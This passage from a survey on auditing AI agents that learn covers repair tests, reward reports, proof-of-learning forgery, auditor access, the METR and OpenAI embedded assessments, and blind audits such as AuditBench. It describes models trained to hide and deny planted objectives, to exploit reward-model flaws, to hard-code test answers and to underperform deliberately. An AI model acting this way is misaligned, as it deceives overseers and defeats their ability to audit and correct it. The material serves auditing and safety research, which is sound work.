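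Researchers have tested repairs far less than attacks. The survey compares 12 groups of evaluations by the stages they cover. Almost all directly test whether stored material affects later behaviour. None fully tests rollback or verified deletion, although a few cover parts of them, and none tests whether a user can challenge what an agent has stored. These are selected studies, so the comparison does not measure how common such tests are across the field.

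SafeEvolve, which has had one of the more complete tests, rewrites unsafe instructions in new skills and retires skills linked to bad outcomes. It reduced the rate at which attacks carried over into new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. Success on ordinary tasks hardly changed while the agent was learning but fell from 53.3% to 40.7% in later sessions, so the method also removed much of the benefit of reusing skills.

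An agent that passes its tests immediately after a repair may fail them later. Chen and colleagues propose letting the agent resume learning for a set number of updates and then repeating the same tests. This would be essential for the service agent, because customers would still give high ratings for unreasonable refunds and the agent could learn to grant them again.

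## What an outside auditor needs: records, access and tested methods

A change record helps an outside auditor only if it is accurate and the developer lets her see it. She also needs methods tested on systems where the answer was already known. Otherwise, when she finds no problem, she cannot tell whether there is none or her methods are unable to detect it.

### Reward Reports

The usual machine learning documents describe something finished. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a model's intended uses and test results. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed adding a reward report, which describes what a system optimises. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a template that a developer fills in before release and updates while the system is in use.

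Gilbert and colleagues explain why issuing a new model card for each version would not serve the same purpose. The effects of an update depend on how people respond to it, so an update can undo earlier efforts to limit harm. A model card also doesn't record why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected from it and what evidence would prove them wrong. Many customers use a model through an interface that stays the same when the model behind it changes.

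The template covers the goal of the optimisation, the details of the reward, the measures that the system optimises and those that the developer only monitors. It also includes a log of changes and the conditions that would trigger an update to the report. The worked examples cover Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the game-playing program MuZero, film recommendation and traffic control.

An entry for Composer might have stated that Cursor discards training examples with invalid tool calls, that it expects this not to change how often the model makes such calls, and that a rising rate would be evidence against that expectation. An auditor who read the entry could have asked for the rate. For GPT-4o, the measures to track but not optimise could have included sycophancy. In both cases, someone would still have had to think of the right measure. The report also depends on the developer's honesty,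 since a developer can describe one reward and train on another.

### Checking that a training record is true

A developer can make later tampering detectable by publishing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the record. Hashing an agent's notes and skills takes little computing because the files are small. But a matching hash shows only that the record has not changed since the hash was published, so a log that was false from the start would still pass the check.

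Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking the log by repeating parts of the training:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the settings and the examples used in each step.
2. The auditor chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints. For each, she loads the checkpoint at the start and repeats the k steps.
3. She compares her resulting weights W′ with the recorded weights W, and accepts the interval if distance(W, W′) ≤ δ.

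The tolerance δ is needed because different chips round numbers differently, so even a genuine record will not match exactly. Suppose the log has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 20 of them, chosen at random, which takes 2% of the original compute. If the developer faked 100 intervals, the auditor has a chance of about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of catching at least one. If the developer faked only one, the chance is 2%. The original scheme picks the intervals in which the weights changed most, rather than choosing at random.

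Jia and colleagues designed the scheme mainly to settle who owns a model, and argued from experiments that forging a record would take as much work as training honestly. Other researchers soon found a counterexample. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), including several of the scheme's inventors, then showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forgery was possible under many settings of the check, with a fraction of the work earlier forgeries needed. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

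One later scheme, from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), tightens the check by requiring the developer to commit in advance to the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. It also tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the documents logged just before it, since a network temporarily memorises what it has just seen. These checks caught all the forgeries known at the time.

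*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The developer records how certain numbers were rounded, so an auditor with a different type of chip can reproduce the weights exactly. If her final weights differ from the developer's, she can find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the stretch of training she is checking, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps.

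These methods require the auditor to see the training data, which a company may refuse to show. A zero-knowledge proof, which ExpProof uses for explanations, removes the need to show it. The developer publishes commitments to the data and the model, then proves that running the stated algorithm on that data produces that model. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built such a system, Kaizen. On an image classifier with 10 million parameters, proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes, and checking the proof took 0.13 seconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

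| Method | What the auditor checks | Main cost | Largest model tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Repeating chosen intervals gives nearly the same weights | Part of the training compute | About 25 million |
| Proof of training data | The same, plus the advance seed and signs of memorisation | Part of the training compute, and disclosure of the data | About 1 billion |
| Exact replication | Repeating the training gives identical weights | All of the training compute, and disclosure of the data | 117 million |
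| Zero-knowledge proof | A short proof is valid | Very large for the developer, tiny for the auditor | 10 million |

All four methods check whether the weights were computed correctly from the data, but not whether the data are genuine. This matters more for a learning agent than for a model with a fixed dataset. An auditor of Composer could confirm that a checkpoint would have produced the logged actions with the logged probabilities, but she could not recompute the users' reactions. If the developer had invented some of those reactions, even a flawless proof would show only that the weights were computed correctly from false rewards. To detect the false data, she would need evidence from outside the training system, such as records that users hold themselves.

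### Why querying the model is not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs.
- With grey-box access, she also sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities of different words.
- With white-box access, she can read the weights and activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model.
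- With outside-the-box access, she can see the code, data, documentation and internal test results.

An auditor limited to queries finds only the failures she happens to trigger. Gradients can guide her towards inputs that cause a failure, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities the model does not normally show. Casper and colleagues also argue that explanations computed from queries alone are unreliable.

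For questions about learning, access to the development process may matter more than access to the weights. An auditor with only the weights would not have found Composer's discard rule or the new reward in the GPT-4o update.

Companies object that deep access is dangerous. Each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of a leak, and training details would help competitors. Auditors often need those same details. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes this overlap as a key sticking point in negotiations over what evaluators may publish.

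Casper and colleagues reply that companies can reduce the risk without refusing access. An auditor can run white-box tests through a controlled interface that doesn't allow the weights to be downloaded, or work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as auditors in other industries do. These measures protect against theft better than they protect trade secrets, because an auditor who learns how one company trains its models will still know it when auditing a competitor.

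Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic adopted the on-site approach. It gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, nearly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see more than it publishes and report evidence and conclusions to the public.

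Anthropic has given the METR team company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

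Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

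A first test of these terms came within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR disclosed the extent of the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

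The right to describe redactions therefore worked as intended, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This is a particular problem because METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The subject may partly explain the redactions, since evidence about faster AI research is unusually close to a trade secret. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks of misaligned agents inside the companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

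Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its own examiner, METR.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task.

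| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The coverage and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
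| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Two of these tasks directly concern learning. METR can sample checkpoints from the training run and records of what the model did at the time, so it can try to find when a habit appeared. Apollo has to assess, among other claims, whether training gave the model an incentive to subvert its developers. No test of the finished model could settle that claim, so OpenAI is giving Apollo training data and records of interventions in the training.

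OpenAI's outside assessors have different publication terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce, by contrast, cannot share results about models that only OpenAI uses. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings for both the company and the public.

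In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say these terms fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

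The restriction on conversations matters for auditing how agents learn because many decisions about rewards and data are never formally documented, and employees can tell an auditor which records to ask for. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Generous access can give auditors more material than they can review themselves, and the audit is then limited by the quality of the AI agents they use to analyse it. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key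 details.

### Blind audits of a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting an objective in a model and asking people who don't know it to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model first learned from synthetic documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. It also exploited flaws that the further training had not covered, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

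Four teams investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, hostile prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

This supports the case for deeper access, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. Searching the data was also easier than usual, because the data included documents that described the flaws. Composer's training data, by contrast, contained no document about invalid tool calls.

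*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another blind test, by Taylor and colleagues, in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### AuditBench

People cannot repeat a blind audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent investigate 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

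They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, training one version on example conversations and another on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each version not to admit the behaviour, once with a milder method and once with a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

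| Tool | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Many varied raw-text prompts, which the model continues | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied answer openings, which the model must complete | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

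In the three best tools, a second model writes the prompts. The same techniques did no better than chat alone when the investigator had to write its own prompts. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the investigator never used it.

The results depended heavily on how the models were trained, which the averages don't show. With raw-text continuation, the investigator succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, and 82.6% of the time after the stronger training. On the models that concealed their behaviour best, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, the average across tools was only 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse on these models than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

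Tools that read or change the model's internals helped only on the easiest models, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue and the investigator failed to use it. For example, one model hard-coded the answers to programming tests it could not pass legitimately. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the hard-coding.

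A tool can also distract an investigator. With the Petri summaries, the investigator found the model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it found the model that secretly prioritised animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Steering models towards honesty led them to confess to faults they didn't have.

The best tools needed only inputs and outputs, which seems to contradict the argument for white-box access. But they still required more access than an ordinary customer gets, since many commercial products don't let users submit raw text or write the start of the model's answer. More importantly, the investigator never saw the training data, the code or a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, so AuditBench doesn't test the access that helped the successful teams in the earlier blind audit, or a comparison of activations before and after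 training. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of their tools.

An auditor needs success rates like these to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and she never raises a false alarm. If her method finds 87% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has one from 10% to about 1.5%. If it finds 22%, the probability falls only to about 8%, so she has learned very little.

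### Planted and natural objectives

These rates carry over to real audits only to the extent that planted behaviours resemble those that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they planted theirs through narrow fine-tuning, which leaves clear traces in the activations and may make the behaviours easier to find than those that develop over months of varied training.

Natural habits can also be easier to find than planted ones. The AuditBench models were trained to deny their behaviour, while nothing suggests that Composer hid its invalid calls, which anyone could count. Natural habits are also often caused by the reward, and an auditor with a truthful Reward Report could look for the cause there. An agent could still learn to hide its faults if training penalised it for admitting them, but nobody knows whether this would resemble concealment that was trained deliberately.

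The task is also different. The AuditBench investigator knew there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor of a commercial agent doesn't know whether a problem exists, and nine false accusations would ruin her credibility. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a model without one.

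The model in the earlier blind audit is somewhat closer to a natural case, because it extended its objective to flaws that its training had not rewarded. A more realistic test would let a behaviour develop through a flawed reward over many rounds, as Composer's did, and would include models trained with a sound reward. The investigators would get checkpoints and training records, some of them false. Developers could also use their own past failures. For example, OpenAI could give blind auditors the April 2025 version of GPT-4o and the versions before and after it, to test whether current methods can identify a real failure that the company's own tests missed.
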